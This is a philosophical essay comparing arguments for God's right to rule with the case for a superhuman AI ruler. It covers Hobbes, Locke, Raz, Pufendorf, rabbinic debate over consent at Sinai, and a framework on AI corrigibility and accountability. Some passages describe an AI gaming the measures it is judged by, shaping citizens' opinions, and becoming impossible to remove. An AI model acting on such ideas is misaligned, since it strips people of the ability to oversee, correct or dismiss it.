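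An AI would be in God's position as maker if it created persons. Suppose an AI designed digital minds, people who exist as software and can think, talk, plan and suffer. It intended each of them to exist and chose their abilities and temperaments. It knows what every part of them does and can repair any fault. It also keeps them running from moment to moment, much as theologians say God sustains the world.

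This AI would meet every condition Locke set for parents. Locke says that anyone who could really frame a living creature and put a soul into it "might indeed have some pretence to destroy his own workmanship". ("Pretence" then meant a claim, not necessarily a false one.) Taken at face value, the passage gives the AI at least some claim to delete the digital minds whenever it likes.

Franklin-Hall asks in a footnote whether people who learned to design a rational being would have a creator's rights over it. He suggests that Locke may have been too pessimistic in assuming that people could never learn to do this. Perhaps Locke could reply that people are God's workmanship, so whatever they make belongs to God as well. That reply would also cover an AI made by people. But then, as Franklin-Hall admits, Locke didn't need to argue that parents are ignorant of anatomy. He could have just told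 Filmer that God owns whatever parents make.

Locke could also deny that the AI has a creator's right to rule its digital minds, since it produces them from existing chips and electricity rather than creating them from nothing. But his own theory of nature weakens this distinction. Aquinas thought that a living thing gets its nature from its soul, which no craftsman could supply, whereas Locke thought that a thing's nature consists in how its parts are arranged. On Locke's theory, an AI that arranged all the parts of a digital mind would have decided its nature, which was supposed to be the creator's privilege. Locke could still say that only God can make an arrangement of parts think, so God rather than the AI would turn the parts into a mind.

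Locke's account of who counts as a moral being would give him a better reason to deny that the AI owned the digital minds. In the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he says that if anyone found a monkey that could reason with general ideas, it would be subject to the moral law and, in that sense, a man. By this standard, the digital minds would count as men too. If the AI could also understand the moral law, it would be their fellow subject under God, with no more right to use them than a human has to use a neighbour.

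A follower of Locke who believes in God can therefore say that the digital minds belong to God and not to the AI. One who doesn't believe in God recognises no prior owner, and so must either accept that the minds are the AI's property or deny that making a person gives ownership. Most people would find the first option appalling. If the AI deleted a mind because it had become bored with that mind's conversation, having written every line of the mind's code would be no defence. The natural conclusion is that making a person, however completely, doesn't give anyone ownership of that person.

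This is a more serious problem for the workmanship argument than Huemer's example, because the AI need not be wicked and it meets Locke's own conditions. A theist can point out that the digital minds depend more deeply on God than on the AI, since God also made the matter and the laws of nature that the AI relied on. That difference is real, but in other cases, the more completely someone depends on another, the more care the other owes them. It isn't obvious why complete dependence should instead make someone property.

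On Hadsell's account, the AI would have the duties of a parent. It couldn't simply abandon the minds it had made, and it might have some authority over them while they were learning to look after themselves. But it could make them fully mature from the start, and then, if Swan is right, it would never have authority over them.

The AI might also design minds that never matured, or that could be happy only in its company. The second possibility is awkward for Hadsell, who argues that God made people with a need that only God can meet, and that the duty to meet it gives God authority. An AI that built a need for itself into its creatures could make the same argument. Hadsell would probably answer that a relationship with God really is the best thing for people, whereas the digital minds would merely have a craving that suited their maker. That seems right, but it means that creating the need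 isn't enough to give a maker authority, and that God's authority depends on how good the relationship is.

Even if the AI had a right to rule the digital minds it made, it would have no authority over the human beings in the same society, whom it didn't make. A father's authority over his children likewise doesn't extend to his neighbors.

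## Do greater power, wisdom and goodness give a right to rule?

If God's right to rule doesn't come from having made people, it might come from God's power, wisdom and goodness. Arguments from these qualities are easier to extend to AI, because an AI might become stronger, wiser and perhaps kinder than any human ruler.

### Power

In chapter 31 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes derives God's right to rule from "irresistible power" alone. He denies that it comes from creation or from any gratitude people owe their creator.

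Hobbes's argument starts from the state of nature, in which people have no government. He thinks everyone there has a right to everything, including a right to rule everybody else. But nobody is strong enough to use that right, and people who try end up at war. They therefore agree to give it up and set up a sovereign to protect them. Anyone the others couldn't resist would have had no reason to join this agreement, and would still have the right to rule them all. Hobbes concludes that God, whom nobody can resist, still has that right.

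On this view, God may make people suffer even if they have done nothing wrong. In the Bible, Job loses his children, his wealth and his health, although he is innocent. His friends assume he must have sinned. God rejects their explanation but doesn't give Job another one. He asks Job where he was when God laid the foundations of the earth. Hobbes reads this as an argument from power. He adds that God also afflicts animals, which can't sin.

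Hobbes says that a man with irresistible power would have had the same right to rule as God, so his argument would also apply to an AI that nobody could resist, even if it were neither wise nor kind. People who favour a benevolent AI ruler should find this awkward, since a cruel AI with the same power would have an equal right to rule.

Even for God, the argument may establish a right to rule without establishing a duty to obey. In Hobbes's state of nature, people who have a right to something do no wrong by taking it, but others also do no wrong by stopping them. In *De Cive* (1642), Hobbes says that the weak have an obligation to obey because they have no hope of resisting. But a hostage locked in a cellar also has no hope of resisting, and has no duty to stay there.

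Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and lawyer, accepted Hobbes's argument in 1669 but later rejected it. In his *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), he attacked the idea that "justice is tyrannically defined as what best pleases the most powerful". In an essay from about 1703, which Celi Hirata translated into Portuguese as *Meditação sobre a noção comum de justiça* (2024), he compared Hobbes to Thrasymachus, the character in Plato's *Republic* who says that justice is whatever suits the strongest. He thought Hobbes confused what someone can do with what they ought to do.

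Leibniz asks readers to suppose that a devil ruled the world. People might honour it in the hope that it would hurt them less, but it would still be wicked. He also mentions two tyrants of ancient Sicily, a father and son both called Dionysius. The father destroyed many honest people and stayed in power, while his less cruel son was overthrown and became a schoolmaster in Corinth. If success made actions just, the father would have acted more justly than the son.

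Hobbes could answer that neither tyrant had irresistible power. A note in Hirata's translation quotes his reply to a critic, Bishop John Bramhall, that irresistible power justifies everything its owner does and that less power doesn't. This standard would also exclude an AI that people could defeat by cutting off its electricity. But if nobody could resist the devil, Hobbes would still have to say that it ruled by right.

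In the second part of the essay, published in the original French as *Sur la notion commune de la justice*, Leibniz imagines an immortal and invulnerable being that has nothing to fear or gain from people. People usually have a selfish reason to treat others fairly, because others may take revenge or return a favour, but this being would have no such reason. Leibniz expects Hobbes to say that it could treat people as its conquest. Leibniz replies that God is in the same position and is still just, because God takes pleasure in perfection. He adds that the best human beings act from a similar motive and would remain just even if they could get away with a great crime. A sufficiently powerful AI would also have little to fear from people, so people would have to hope that it cared about justice for its own sake.

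Leibniz defines justice as goodness guided by wisdom, and thinks power only helps a just ruler put justice into practice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz* adds that he based justice on reason and not on the will of any superior, even God. This explains why a ruler needs wisdom and goodness to rule justly, but not yet why a wise and good being should be the ruler.

### Serving one's betters

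John Milton's epic *Paradise Lost* (1667) contains a famous defence of obeying whoever is worthiest. In Book V, God makes his Son king of the angels, and Satan urges his followers to rebel. Satan admits that angels differ in rank and power, but says they are all equally free, so none may reign over the rest. Only one listener, Abdiel, disagrees. He says that God made the angels and that they know from experience how well God looks after them. Satan disputes that God made them, because none of them can remember it.

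In Book VI, Satan and Abdiel meet again on the battlefield, and Satan mocks the loyal angels as servile. Abdiel replies that God and nature both require obedience "When he who rules is worthiest, and excels / Them whom he governs". He says that real servitude is serving someone unwise, or someone who has rebelled against his superior, as Satan's followers do.

This is a good reply to Satan, because he objects to God's rule but not to his own, but it is less convincing as a general principle. If servitude depended only on the ruler's character, a slave with an admirable enough owner would not be in servitude. And if being worthier gave someone a right to rule, every angel would have to obey every better angel, and many of their orders would conflict.

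Milton, who had defended the execution of King Charles I, could have said that kings are seldom worthier than their subjects. A superior artificial ruler would be wiser than its subjects, and possibly better behaved, so it might pass Abdiel's test of worthiness more easily than any king. But somebody has to judge who is worthier. Abdiel starts out as one of Satan's followers, then judges for himself and turns against Satan, while a third of the angels judge the other way. People choosing between two AI systems would have to make a similar judgement about minds much less familiar to them than angels are to each other.

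The Genevan jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui defended a more careful version of Abdiel's view in the eighteenth century. In *Of the foundation of sovereignty, or the right of commanding*, he says that the first reasonable response to a malignant power is to resist it and, if possible, destroy it. He doesn't think excellence alone gives a right to command either. If someone told him that a being surpassed him in every way, he would still want to know how it intended to treat him. If it were indifferent to him, he would be as free as if it didn't exist.

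Burlamaqui thinks that a being has a right to command if it combines superior power with wisdom and goodness. He says that rational beings can't help approving of such a ruler, and that to approve of its power is to acknowledge its right. But people can approve of how someone would use power without acknowledging any right to it. A voter may think that the losing candidate would have made an excellent president without thinking that she has a right to the office.

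His argument also depends on a ruler that has these qualities "in the very highest degree" and cannot be mistaken about what is good for people or how to achieve it. An AI that was merely much better than humans would not meet that description.

### Pufendorf's list

Burlamaqui was developing the ideas of Samuel von Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German jurist. Pufendorf, in *The First Book on the Duty of Man and Citizen*, says that a superior who imposes an obligation needs both the power to punish and just reasons for limiting other people's freedom. Someone with nothing but power can frighten people into obeying, but once the fear has gone, they have no reason to go on. Pufendorf accepts three reasons:

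- The superior has given the other person conspicuous benefits.
- The superior demonstrably wishes the other person well, can look after them better than they can look after themselves, and actually claims control over them.
- The other person has willingly agreed to obey.

An AI could easily confer great benefits, perhaps by curing diseases or making everyone richer. But the discoverers of insulin saved millions of lives, and diabetics have never had a duty to obey them. Burlamaqui thought that a benefit calls only for gratitude. It would also be hard to say how much credit the AI deserved, since engineers designed it and millions of people wrote the text it learned from.

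Pufendorf's second reason best fits a superior artificial ruler. The AI would probably be better than most people at choosing their pensions, diets and medicines. It is benevolent by definition, although real citizens would want the proof of goodwill that Pufendorf requires. He also requires the superior to claim control, but doesn't explain why. Perhaps he saw that, without this condition, every kind and clever person would have authority over all their neighbours. But the condition doesn't solve the problem, because most people would ignore a kind and clever neighbour who claimed to be in charge of them. The reason works much better for parents of small children, since most adults manage their own lives well enough even if somebody else could do it better.

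An AI could also meet Pufendorf's last condition if people agreed to obey it. Its authority would then come from their agreement, not from its power, wisdom or goodness.

### Murphy's gap between reasons and authority

In *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2002), Mark Murphy argues that even a perfectly wise and good God would not have practical authority over people simply because of these perfections. Hadsell explains that a command from someone with practical authority must be at least part of the reason doing as they say is right.

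Suppose God tells a woman to leave her city tonight. God knows everything and means her well, so she can be certain that leaving is right. It may be right because an earthquake is coming, in which case it would have been right even if God had said nothing. The command is then perfect evidence that she ought to leave, but the earthquake is the reason she ought to. God's goodness assures her that the command is not a trick, but it doesn't seem to give her a duty to do things because God says so.

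David Baggett and Jerry Walls try to derive God's authority from all his perfections together. They argue that if nobody could have a good reason to refuse a perfect being's authority, everyone ought to accept it. Hadsell replies that this shows only that people ought to put themselves under God's authority, not that they are already under it. Similarly, a defendant might be foolish to turn down the best barrister in the country, but she can't plead for him until he hires her.

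Murphy rejects the argument that authority is itself a perfection, so that a God without it would be less than perfect. It does seem odd to treat a position in relation to other people as an excellence of one's own, since God is presumably no less perfect for lacking other positions of this kind, such as being someone's employer.

Murphy's alternative is the compliance thesis, which Swan describes as the view that God's perfections give everyone reason both to do what God says and to accept God's authority. Murphy thinks that people have to accept this authority before they are under it, because human beings are "in large measure self-directing", able to find out what reasons they have, weigh them and decide what to do.

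Someone who accepts only the compliance thesis and someone who believes in God's authority might behave exactly alike, but they would disagree about what is wrong with a person who ignores God. The first would say the person is foolish, or is wronging whoever gets hurt. The second would add that the person is disobedient, and that God is entitled to demand better.

The disagreement matters more when the ruler can make mistakes. If God never makes a mistake, people always have a reason besides God's authority to do what God commands. An AI would sometimes command the wrong thing, and any duty to obey it then would have to come largely from its authority.

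### Raz's reply and the flood defences

Joseph Raz's account of authority offers the best reply to Murphy. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argues that an authority exists to serve the people under it. Its directives should rest on reasons that already apply to those people. It normally has authority over them if they would act on those reasons better by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis. He makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly, such as whom to befriend.

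If Raz is right, having excellent reason to follow someone's directives is very close to being under their authority. A perfect God would then have authority over nearly everything. But Raz requires an authority only to do better than its subjects would on their own, not to be perfect, and an AI might meet that standard.

Suppose a country has to plan 100 flood schemes. For each one, it can either raise the river walls or dig a basin upstream to hold the water, and only one of these is right. An AI chooses correctly 95 times and the best officials 80 times, so the country will make 15 fewer mistakes if it follows the AI than if it follows the officials.

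The officials might prefer to follow the AI only when they agree with it. If its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, both will be right about 76 schemes and both will be wrong about one. They will disagree about the other 23, and the AI will be right about 19 of those. If the officials overrule it every time they disagree, they will be back to 80 correct choices. If they overrule it at random in half of the disagreements, they will make 87 or 88 correct choices. Overruling it helps only if they can identify cases in which they are more likely than the AI to be right. This supports Raz's view that a good authority's directives should replace people's own judgement.

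A high overall score can hide weaknesses. The AI might get 89 out of 90 river schemes right but only 6 out of 10 coastal ones, while the officials get 8 of the coastal ones right. The country should then follow the AI on rivers and the officials on coasts. On Raz's account, authority can vary by subject and by person, so a brilliant hydrologist might have no duty to follow the AI at all.

The figures also depend on everyone agreeing what counts as a correct choice. A basin might save a city by flooding a village, and skill at predicting water levels cannot settle whether that is fair. If the AI's designers measured success by the value of the property saved, the AI could score 95 while protecting rich districts and letting poor ones flood.

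Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, identifies two further problems with judging a very advanced AI by its results. First, the AI may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it. After 20 years of AI flood planning, the officials' score of 80 would be out of date, and there might be no officials left with enough practice to set a new one. Second, the AI could predict which measurements people would judge it by and influence those measurements.

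Even if the figures are sound, they only show that people would do well to follow the AI. Suppose it tells a town to dig a basin, and the council raises the river walls instead. The council has probably made a mistake and endangered the town's residents, who would have good reason to vote it out. But the figures don't show that the council had a duty to obey the AI in addition to its duty to protect the town.

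An example that Hadsell takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall supports the same conclusion. A personal trainer could transform the life of someone who did what he said, but he has no authority over people who haven't hired him. If he shouted at a stranger in the park to do 20 press-ups, the stranger could reasonably tell him to mind his own business, even if the press-ups would do the stranger good. Raz might say that people should decide this for themselves. That is plausible for press-ups, but much less so for flood defences, because a town's choice can drown people who had no say in it.

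A better reply for Raz's supporters is that flood defences require people to act together. If one town raises its walls, it may send the water on to the next. Somebody has to choose a single plan, and once they have, a farmer living on the site of the planned basin may have a new duty not to block the digging. The decision helps to create that duty, so it passes Murphy's test.

However, an elected council could create the same duty by choosing a slightly worse plan, provided that people generally went along with it. Accuracy alone also couldn't determine which of several equally accurate AIs was in charge. If two AIs were each right 95 times in 100 and their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about nine or ten schemes in every 100. The farmer couldn't have a duty to obey both, so he would need to know which one the country had agreed to follow, or was actually following.

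The AI's record is therefore a strong reason to give it the job. It doesn't show that the AI already has the job, or that people who haven't appointed it are disobeying it. Raz's account is more persuasive once an institution is in place and people rely on its decisions, but by then something other than superior wisdom has put the institution there.

### Rost's six requirements

The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing best to having authority the "expert/boss fallacy". Rost builds this objection into a framework for judging proposals to give an AI a role in government. The AI he imagines is more limited than the superior artificial ruler, with a single task such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep control of everything else, can overrule or dissolve the AI, and must renew its mandate from time to time. Rost also assumes the AI is at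 least trying to do its job.

Rost takes most of his six requirements from existing work on institutions. He draws legitimacy, non-domination and subsidiarity, which means leaving decisions to the lowest level that can handle them, from the legal scholar Mattias Kumm's principles for authority beyond the state. Accountability comes from Mark Bovens, and institutional resilience from Francis Fukuyama's work on how institutions decay. Rost adds corrigibility, a term from AI safety for a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. He chose requirements that unelected bodies such as central banks normally have to meet, and left out others, such as a fair distribution of wealth.

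| Requirement | What the AI would have to do | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Justify its decisions in terms that citizens can assess | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Non-domination | Remain open to effective challenge | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Stay within the task that people gave it | Structural failure that better design might fix |
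| Resilience | Fail without bringing down the rest of government | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Accountability | Explain itself and face penalties | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Accept correction and shutdown | Failure that technical progress might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if any version of the arrangement would have it and it gets worse as the gap in ability grows. He thinks independent courts might keep the AI to its task if the law set clear limits. This would be difficult, because success would tempt people to go beyond those limits. A parliament pleased with the AI's flood defences might legally give it control of the roads next, and then the hospitals. Several AIs that checked one another might solve the problem of resilience.

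Rost is more pessimistic about legitimacy. People sometimes can't follow a machine's reasoning because they lack the tools to inspect it, but an AI might also reason in ways that no human mind could follow even with full access. Rost expects the second problem with any AI whose advantage comes from thinking in ways that people can't, though he accepts that his verdict would change if people turned out to lack only the tools.

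He also argues that the usual checks on rulers would fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still see whether inflation is on target and replace the governor if it isn't. The overseers of a far more capable AI could no longer evaluate its work for themselves, so they would struggle to understand its explanations, judge its results and know when to penalise it.

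A critic could say that Rost's test is unfair, since he takes its requirements from democratic theory and applies them to a ruler that, by definition, people can't keep up with. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results. For example, central banks do fairly well on accountability, while emergency powers strain corrigibility. This shows that his requirements can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superhuman ruler could meet them. Rost's better reply is that each failure may reveal a limitation of the theory rather than a fault in the ruler, and that people should examine each one separately.

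The God of classical theism would do even worse on most of these requirements. Nobody can correct God, penalise God or shut God down, and Job never got the explanation he wanted. Believers don't usually see this as a reason to deny God's right to rule. Accountability and corrigibility mainly protect people from a ruler's mistakes and bad intentions, which a perfect God doesn't have, though even a perfect ruler might dominate people. An AI that got five in every 100 flood defence schemes wrong would still need oversight, because the people living behind those defences would need a way to discover its mistakes and overrule it.

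## Did God's rule need the consent of the ruled?

Murphy argues that even a perfect God has no authority over people until they accept it. In the Hebrew Bible, the whole people of Israel accepts God's rule.

### The agreement at Sinai

In the Book of Exodus, the Israelites escape from slavery in Egypt and camp at Mount Sinai. Through their leader, Moses, God offers them a covenant, a publicly accepted agreement that sets the terms between God and a people. If they obey God and keep the covenant, they will be his treasure among the nations. Moses puts the offer to the elders, and all the people answer that they will do everything God has said.

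At this point the people have agreed to obey God without hearing any of the laws. God then announces the Ten Commandments and gives Moses many more rules, on subjects such as injuries, loans and festivals. Moses repeats them to the people, who now know the terms and agree again. He writes the laws down and reads the book aloud, and the people agree for a third time.

Forty years later, when most of the adults who left Egypt have died, Moses renews the covenant with their children. In the translation on Sefaria's *Parenting God*, he addresses everyone from the tribal heads to the woodchoppers and water drawers, including women, children and foreigners living in the camp. He also orders a public reading of the law every seven years. His successor, Joshua, later tells the people to choose between God and the other gods they know. When they choose God, Joshua warns that they won't be able to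 serve God, but they insist.

Joshua's speech comes closest to offering the Israelites a real alternative, but he adds that God will destroy them if they return to other gods. Moses similarly warns that God will not forgive anyone who hears the covenant's terms and privately plans to ignore them. He also says the covenant covers people who are not there that day, whom readers have usually taken to be later generations. The Israelites could apparently choose whether to enter the covenant, but neither leader describes a way to leave it.

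### The mountain overhead

Some rabbis doubted that the Israelites had been free to refuse. The Hebrew phrase for "at the foot of the mountain" can also mean "under the mountain". In the Babylonian Talmud, a collection of rabbinic law and debate, Rabbi Avdimi reads it as "under". He says God held the mountain over the people like an overturned tub and told them they would be buried there if they refused his law, the Torah.

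Rabbi Acha bar Jacob replies that this gives the people "a great protest" against the Torah. Novick (2015), in *Standing Under Sinai*, explains that the word for "protest" was a legal term for a document in which witnesses testified that someone had taken part in a transaction against their will. If God threatened the Israelites, they had grounds to cancel the agreement.

Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Freedom, Coercion, and the Nature of the Covenant* quotes a remedy from a third rabbi, Rava, who says that the Jews accepted the Torah again under the Persian king Ahasuerus. In the Book of Esther, his Jewish subjects escape a plot to kill them all and commit themselves to a new annual festival. Rava takes one verse to mean that they also confirmed what their ancestors had accepted. God never appears in the book, so nobody could say that he forced them.

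Modern contract law works in much the same way. A woman who signs a contract at gunpoint can cancel it unless she freely confirms it after the gunman has gone.

Novick traces Avdimi's image to an earlier rabbinic story in which God lifts the mountain to shelter the people from thunder and lightning. The Hebrew verb Avdimi uses can mean "to turn over" or "to compel", which may have helped him change a story about protection into one about a threat.

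Later commentators asked why God would threaten people who had already said yes. The medieval notes known as Tosafot, reproduced in Torah in Motion's *Was Torah Accepted Willingly*, suggest they might have changed their minds when they saw the great fire. The Maharal, a sixteenth-century rabbi in Prague, thought God's threat made the Torah more binding. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Yitro*, he held that people can't break away from the Torah because they could never have escaped it. His position is consistent, but it means God's rule never needed anyone's consent.

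Rava's remedy also came very late. An article from Israel National News asks why God punished the Jews with exile if they were not yet accountable for keeping the Torah. Rava could perhaps answer that their ancestors had accepted it freely under Joshua, though Joshua's warning makes that acceptance less free than it seems.

### Spinoza and the two agreements

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza says in *A Theological-Political Treatise* (1670) that the Israelites freely agreed to God's rule. After leaving Egypt, he says, they owed obedience to nobody. They had already seen God's power save them, and on Moses's advice they transferred their rights to God alone. Spinoza thinks God's right to command began with this kind of agreement. He argues that if people had been under God's law by nature, God would have had no need to make a covenant with them.

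Under the agreement, all the Israelites gave up the same rights and no human being received them, so they remained equal, "as in a democracy". Each of them could consult God and interpret his laws. Spinoza concludes that they had really kept sovereignty themselves.

This arrangement soon ended. When the people heard God speaking out of the fire, they thought they would die. They begged Moses to listen on their behalf and promised to obey whatever God told him. Spinoza treats this promise as a second agreement that cancelled the first. Moses alone could now consult God, so nobody else could judge him or question his account of what God wanted. The people had chosen Moses, but they had lost the right to choose his successor and would have had to accept anyone he named.

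Moses didn't give anyone else the same power. Under the system he left behind, priests interpreted the law but could not govern, and they consulted God only when the leaders asked. The leaders governed but had to follow the priests' interpretation and rely on an army of ordinary citizens.

Spinoza's own theory makes it hard to see why it matters whether the first agreement was free. He says that people who hand over their right to defend themselves, even "under compulsion", must obey whoever receives it for as long as that ruler stays in power. The Israelites would then have been bound even if they had agreed with a mountain over their heads, and Rabbi Acha's protest would fail.

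Spinoza's account of equality is more useful for thinking about AI. If citizens transferred their rights to a superior artificial ruler, none of them would rule the others, just as at Sinai. But in his view the Israelites stayed sovereign because they could all interpret God's laws. An AI would interpret its own laws and correct any citizen who misread them. The transfer would therefore be more like the second agreement, with the AI in the place of Moses. The citizens would be equal to one another but have no share in the government.

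### Hobbes's different use of the same story

Hobbes wrote about the biblical covenants before Spinoza and used them to support the power of kings. McQueen (2018) reports that Old Testament passages made up 16 per cent of the biblical citations in Hobbes's *Elements of Law*, 52 per cent in *De Cive* and 44 per cent in *Leviathan*. Over the years he wrote these books, Moses became his biblical model of a sovereign.

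In chapter 35 of *Leviathan*, *Of the Signification in Scripture of Kingdome of God*, Hobbes says that the kingdom of God was a real state, set up by "the Votes of the People of Israel". Like Spinoza, he thinks the Israelites made God their king by consent. But he thinks God already ruled every nation by power, so the Israelites' consent only gave God an additional title to rule them. In chapter 40, *Of the Rights of the Kingdom of God*, he says that no contract could strengthen everyone's existing duty to obey God.

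Hobbes also allows one person to consent for many others. When God made an earlier covenant with Abraham, the ancestor of the Israelites, he spoke to nobody else in the family. Hobbes says Abraham's will already included the wills of his household and descendants. He infers that people God has not spoken to should take God's commands from their sovereign, as Abraham's family took them from Abraham.

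Moses couldn't claim Abraham's authority because he had not inherited it, and he couldn't prove that God spoke to him just by saying so. Hobbes concludes that Moses's authority came from the people's promise to obey him. They made this promise out of fear, and Spinoza thought they lost their equality by making it. For Hobbes, their fear didn't void the promise, since he argues elsewhere in *Leviathan* that a promise made out of fear can be binding.

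In the Book of Numbers, Korah and his allies complain that the whole people is holy and ask why Moses has set himself above them. Their complaint closely resembles Spinoza's account of the first agreement. The earth swallows some of them and fire kills another 250, and Hobbes takes this as proof that God had made Moses the sole ruler. On his reading, the people consented once, by a promise, and could never appeal to that consent against Moses afterwards.

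### Can someone who never agreed disobey God?

Swan gives consent a much larger role. He argues that God has practical authority only over people who have made a covenant with him, and that the Israelites could have said "no thanks". Most people have never made one, so he concludes that God lacks full authority over them. Swan points out that the Bible's food laws bound the Israelites but not the neighbouring peoples, or even the foreigners living in Israelite towns.

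Swan thinks the repeated renewals show that parents could not simply pass the duty to obey on to their children. Moses's words about absent people seem to count against this, although Swan could reply that Moses was only leaving the offer open to them.

Hadsell, who bases God's authority on parenthood, finds it strange that God could lack authority over a large group of people. If Swan is right, people outside the covenant who ignore God's commands aren't disobeying him, just as a passing pedestrian isn't disobeying a sergeant who shouts orders at recruits. Yet Jews, Christians and Muslims have traditionally believed that God judges everyone. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command*, the philosopher John Hare thinks a view based on consent can't account for this.

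Swan's best reply is probably that God can judge people for the wrongs they do, whether or not they have disobeyed him. The prophet Amos supports this. He condemns Israel's neighbours for atrocities such as killing pregnant women, but condemns the people of Judah, who were within the covenant, for rejecting God's law. Locke thought that where there is no government, anyone may punish a murderer. If so, God could punish murderers without any special authority over them.

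Adam is a harder case. God forbids him to eat the fruit of one tree, though eating fruit has no obvious harm. Genesis doesn't mention Adam agreeing to this rule, yet God punishes him for breaking it. Some Christian theologians speak of a covenant with Adam, but they have to assume that he accepted it. Swan would apparently have to treat the command as excellent advice that Adam ignored, and few Christians would accept that reading.

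Another question is what kind of consent creates authority. Murphy thinks people come under God's authority by deciding to let God's commands settle what they do. Dodsworth (2011), in *Understanding Divine Authority*, tests this with the example of a man who decides to dress however a weather forecaster recommends. If he ignores her one morning, she can call him inconsistent, but she has no more right to complain than anyone else. If she recommends a parka on a hot day, he can stop following her advice.

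Dodsworth concludes that a private decision is not enough, because a real authority can hold people to account, and that requires a relationship between the two sides. Swan's covenant does better because it is public and both sides make commitments. But if people can leave the covenant as easily as grown children can stop deferring to their parents, God's authority over them is nearly as weak as the forecaster's. If they can't, Swan needs to explain why one past agreement should bind them for life.

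### What an AI would have to offer

Consent is one condition that an AI ruler could meet more fully than God could. If classical theism is true, nobody has ever been outside God's power, so no one could negotiate with God from an independent position. But people governed themselves long before AI existed, and they could decide whether to appoint an AI ruler before giving it any power. They could set the terms of its rule, try it in one region and abandon it if they disliked the results.

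Voters would need to know the terms of AI rule before they approved it. A referendum on the principle alone would repeat the Israelites' first answer at Sinai, given before they heard the laws, without the later answers they gave after hearing them. Even a published charter might not give voters enough detail. "The AI will manage public health" could mean ordering vaccines or deciding what everyone eats, and a system much more intelligent than its voters would find uses for that power that none of them had imagined. The charter would have to list what the AI may not do and require a new vote before anyone replaced the AI with a substantially different version.

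Voters would also need a tolerable alternative to an AI ruler. A working government is one. But if rival countries had already appointed AI rulers and were becoming much richer or better armed, voters might feel that they had to do the same. Their choice would then be less free than it looked, even though nobody had threatened them.

A vote would also divide people, whereas in the biblical story everyone at Sinai answers with one voice. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, 70 per cent of them vote, and 60 per cent of those vote for the AI. That makes 21 million in favour, 14 million against and 15 million who did not vote. If authority depends on each person's consent, the AI has authority over only the 21 million, yet it could hardly run separate flood defences for everyone else.

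Elected governments also rule people who voted against them. Their defenders usually justify this by saying that the losers had an equal vote and may win next time. This defence would work for an AI ruler only if people could vote again, which is one reason its authority would need renewal. Another is that new citizens, who never voted on it, keep coming of age. Reading the AI's charter aloud every seven years, as Moses required with the law, would keep people informed, but they would also need the power to vote it down.

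A vote could remove an AI ruler only if the country kept training people who could take over the courts, the tax system and the power grid. Individuals who disliked the AI's rule could emigrate, but only if some other country was governed differently. In the Bible, the Israelites made something like a collective exit when they later asked for a human king. Hobbes thought that they deposed God by doing so, and that God consented.

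A superior artificial ruler is supposed to have final authority, but if citizens can dismiss it, they have final authority over the most important decision, which is who rules. The AI could have it only between votes, like a parliament elected for a fixed term. Someone who wants an AI to rule permanently therefore has to rely on a vote that citizens can't take back.

### Voting for a ruler that cannot be removed

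Suppose an AI has governed for years, nobody can now remove it, and it holds a referendum on its rule. It promises not to punish anyone for voting no, and keeps the promise. A large majority votes yes. This looks like Rava's remedy, in which willing acceptance makes up for a doubtful beginning.

People would still learn very little from the result. A vote shows what people think only if those who disapprove are likely to vote no. When a no vote can't change anything, people might vote yes because they don't trust the AI's promise, hope for favours, or have talked themselves into liking what they can't change.

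Invented figures show how much the result of a vote on an AI's rule can depend on whether people can still remove it. Suppose that in each of two countries, 40 per cent of citizens approve of the AI that rules them, and 95 per cent of those who approve vote yes. In the first country, people can still remove the AI, and 10 per cent of those who disapprove also vote yes, so it loses with 44 per cent of the vote. In the second, people can't remove it, and 80 per cent of those who disapprove vote yes, so it wins with 86 per cent.

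The AI might also have shaped the opinions it was measuring. Spinoza wrote that the most secure ruler has the most influence over his subjects' minds. An AI that taught children and answered everybody's questions would have more influence than any king of Spinoza's day, and it could win an honest count because of that influence.

Such a vote would be poor evidence, and it also couldn't give the AI a right it lacked. People give permission by allowing something they could have refused. If a landlord is going to move into a tenant's spare room whatever she says, her "yes" doesn't give him permission to live there.

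A believer might object that God can't be removed either, so this reasoning would make the covenant worthless too. The reasoning does imply that the Israelites' answer was weak evidence that God deserved to rule them, particularly if there was a mountain over their heads. But most believers don't rely on that answer as evidence, because they think they know from other sources that God is good. They value the covenant as a mutual promise. Citizens would know much less about an AI's character, and the power to dismiss it would be one of their few ways of acting on what they learned.

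The rabbis' two stories about the mountain would both fit an AI that ran the hospitals and power stations. It would protect people, but they would be in serious danger if it stopped running these services. They could be sincerely grateful for its protection and still be afraid to vote against it.

A free vote before the AI took power would be much better evidence, even if voters knew they could never reverse it, because it would show that they wanted the AI when they could still have chosen something else. But it would show only what they wanted then, given what they knew. Eighty years later, almost all of the voters would be dead, and their grandchildren would be living under a ruler they had never had a chance to refuse.

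## Did obedience to God protect people from one another's rule?

The Israelites accepted God's rule at Sinai soon after escaping a human master, and their law connects the two events. In Leviticus 25, God gives Moses rules for an Israelite who becomes so poor that he sells himself to a neighbour. The neighbour must treat him as a hired worker and free him and his children in the jubilee, a year of liberty held every fifty years. If he sells himself to a rich foreigner instead, his relatives may buy him back at a price that falls as the jubilee approaches. God gives the reason that the Israelites are "My servants, whom I brought forth out of the land of Egypt" (from the translation in WideTorah's *Leviticus*), which means that they already belong to him and nobody else may own them.

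The rabbis of the Talmud took this further. Exodus allows a Hebrew slave to refuse his freedom when his term ends, in which case his master pierces his ear against a door. In Steinsaltz Center's *Kiddushin*, the first-century rabbi Yohanan ben Zakkai explains that the ear is pierced because it heard God say at Sinai that the Israelites are his slaves, meaning that they should not be "slaves to slaves". The man heard this and still found himself a master.

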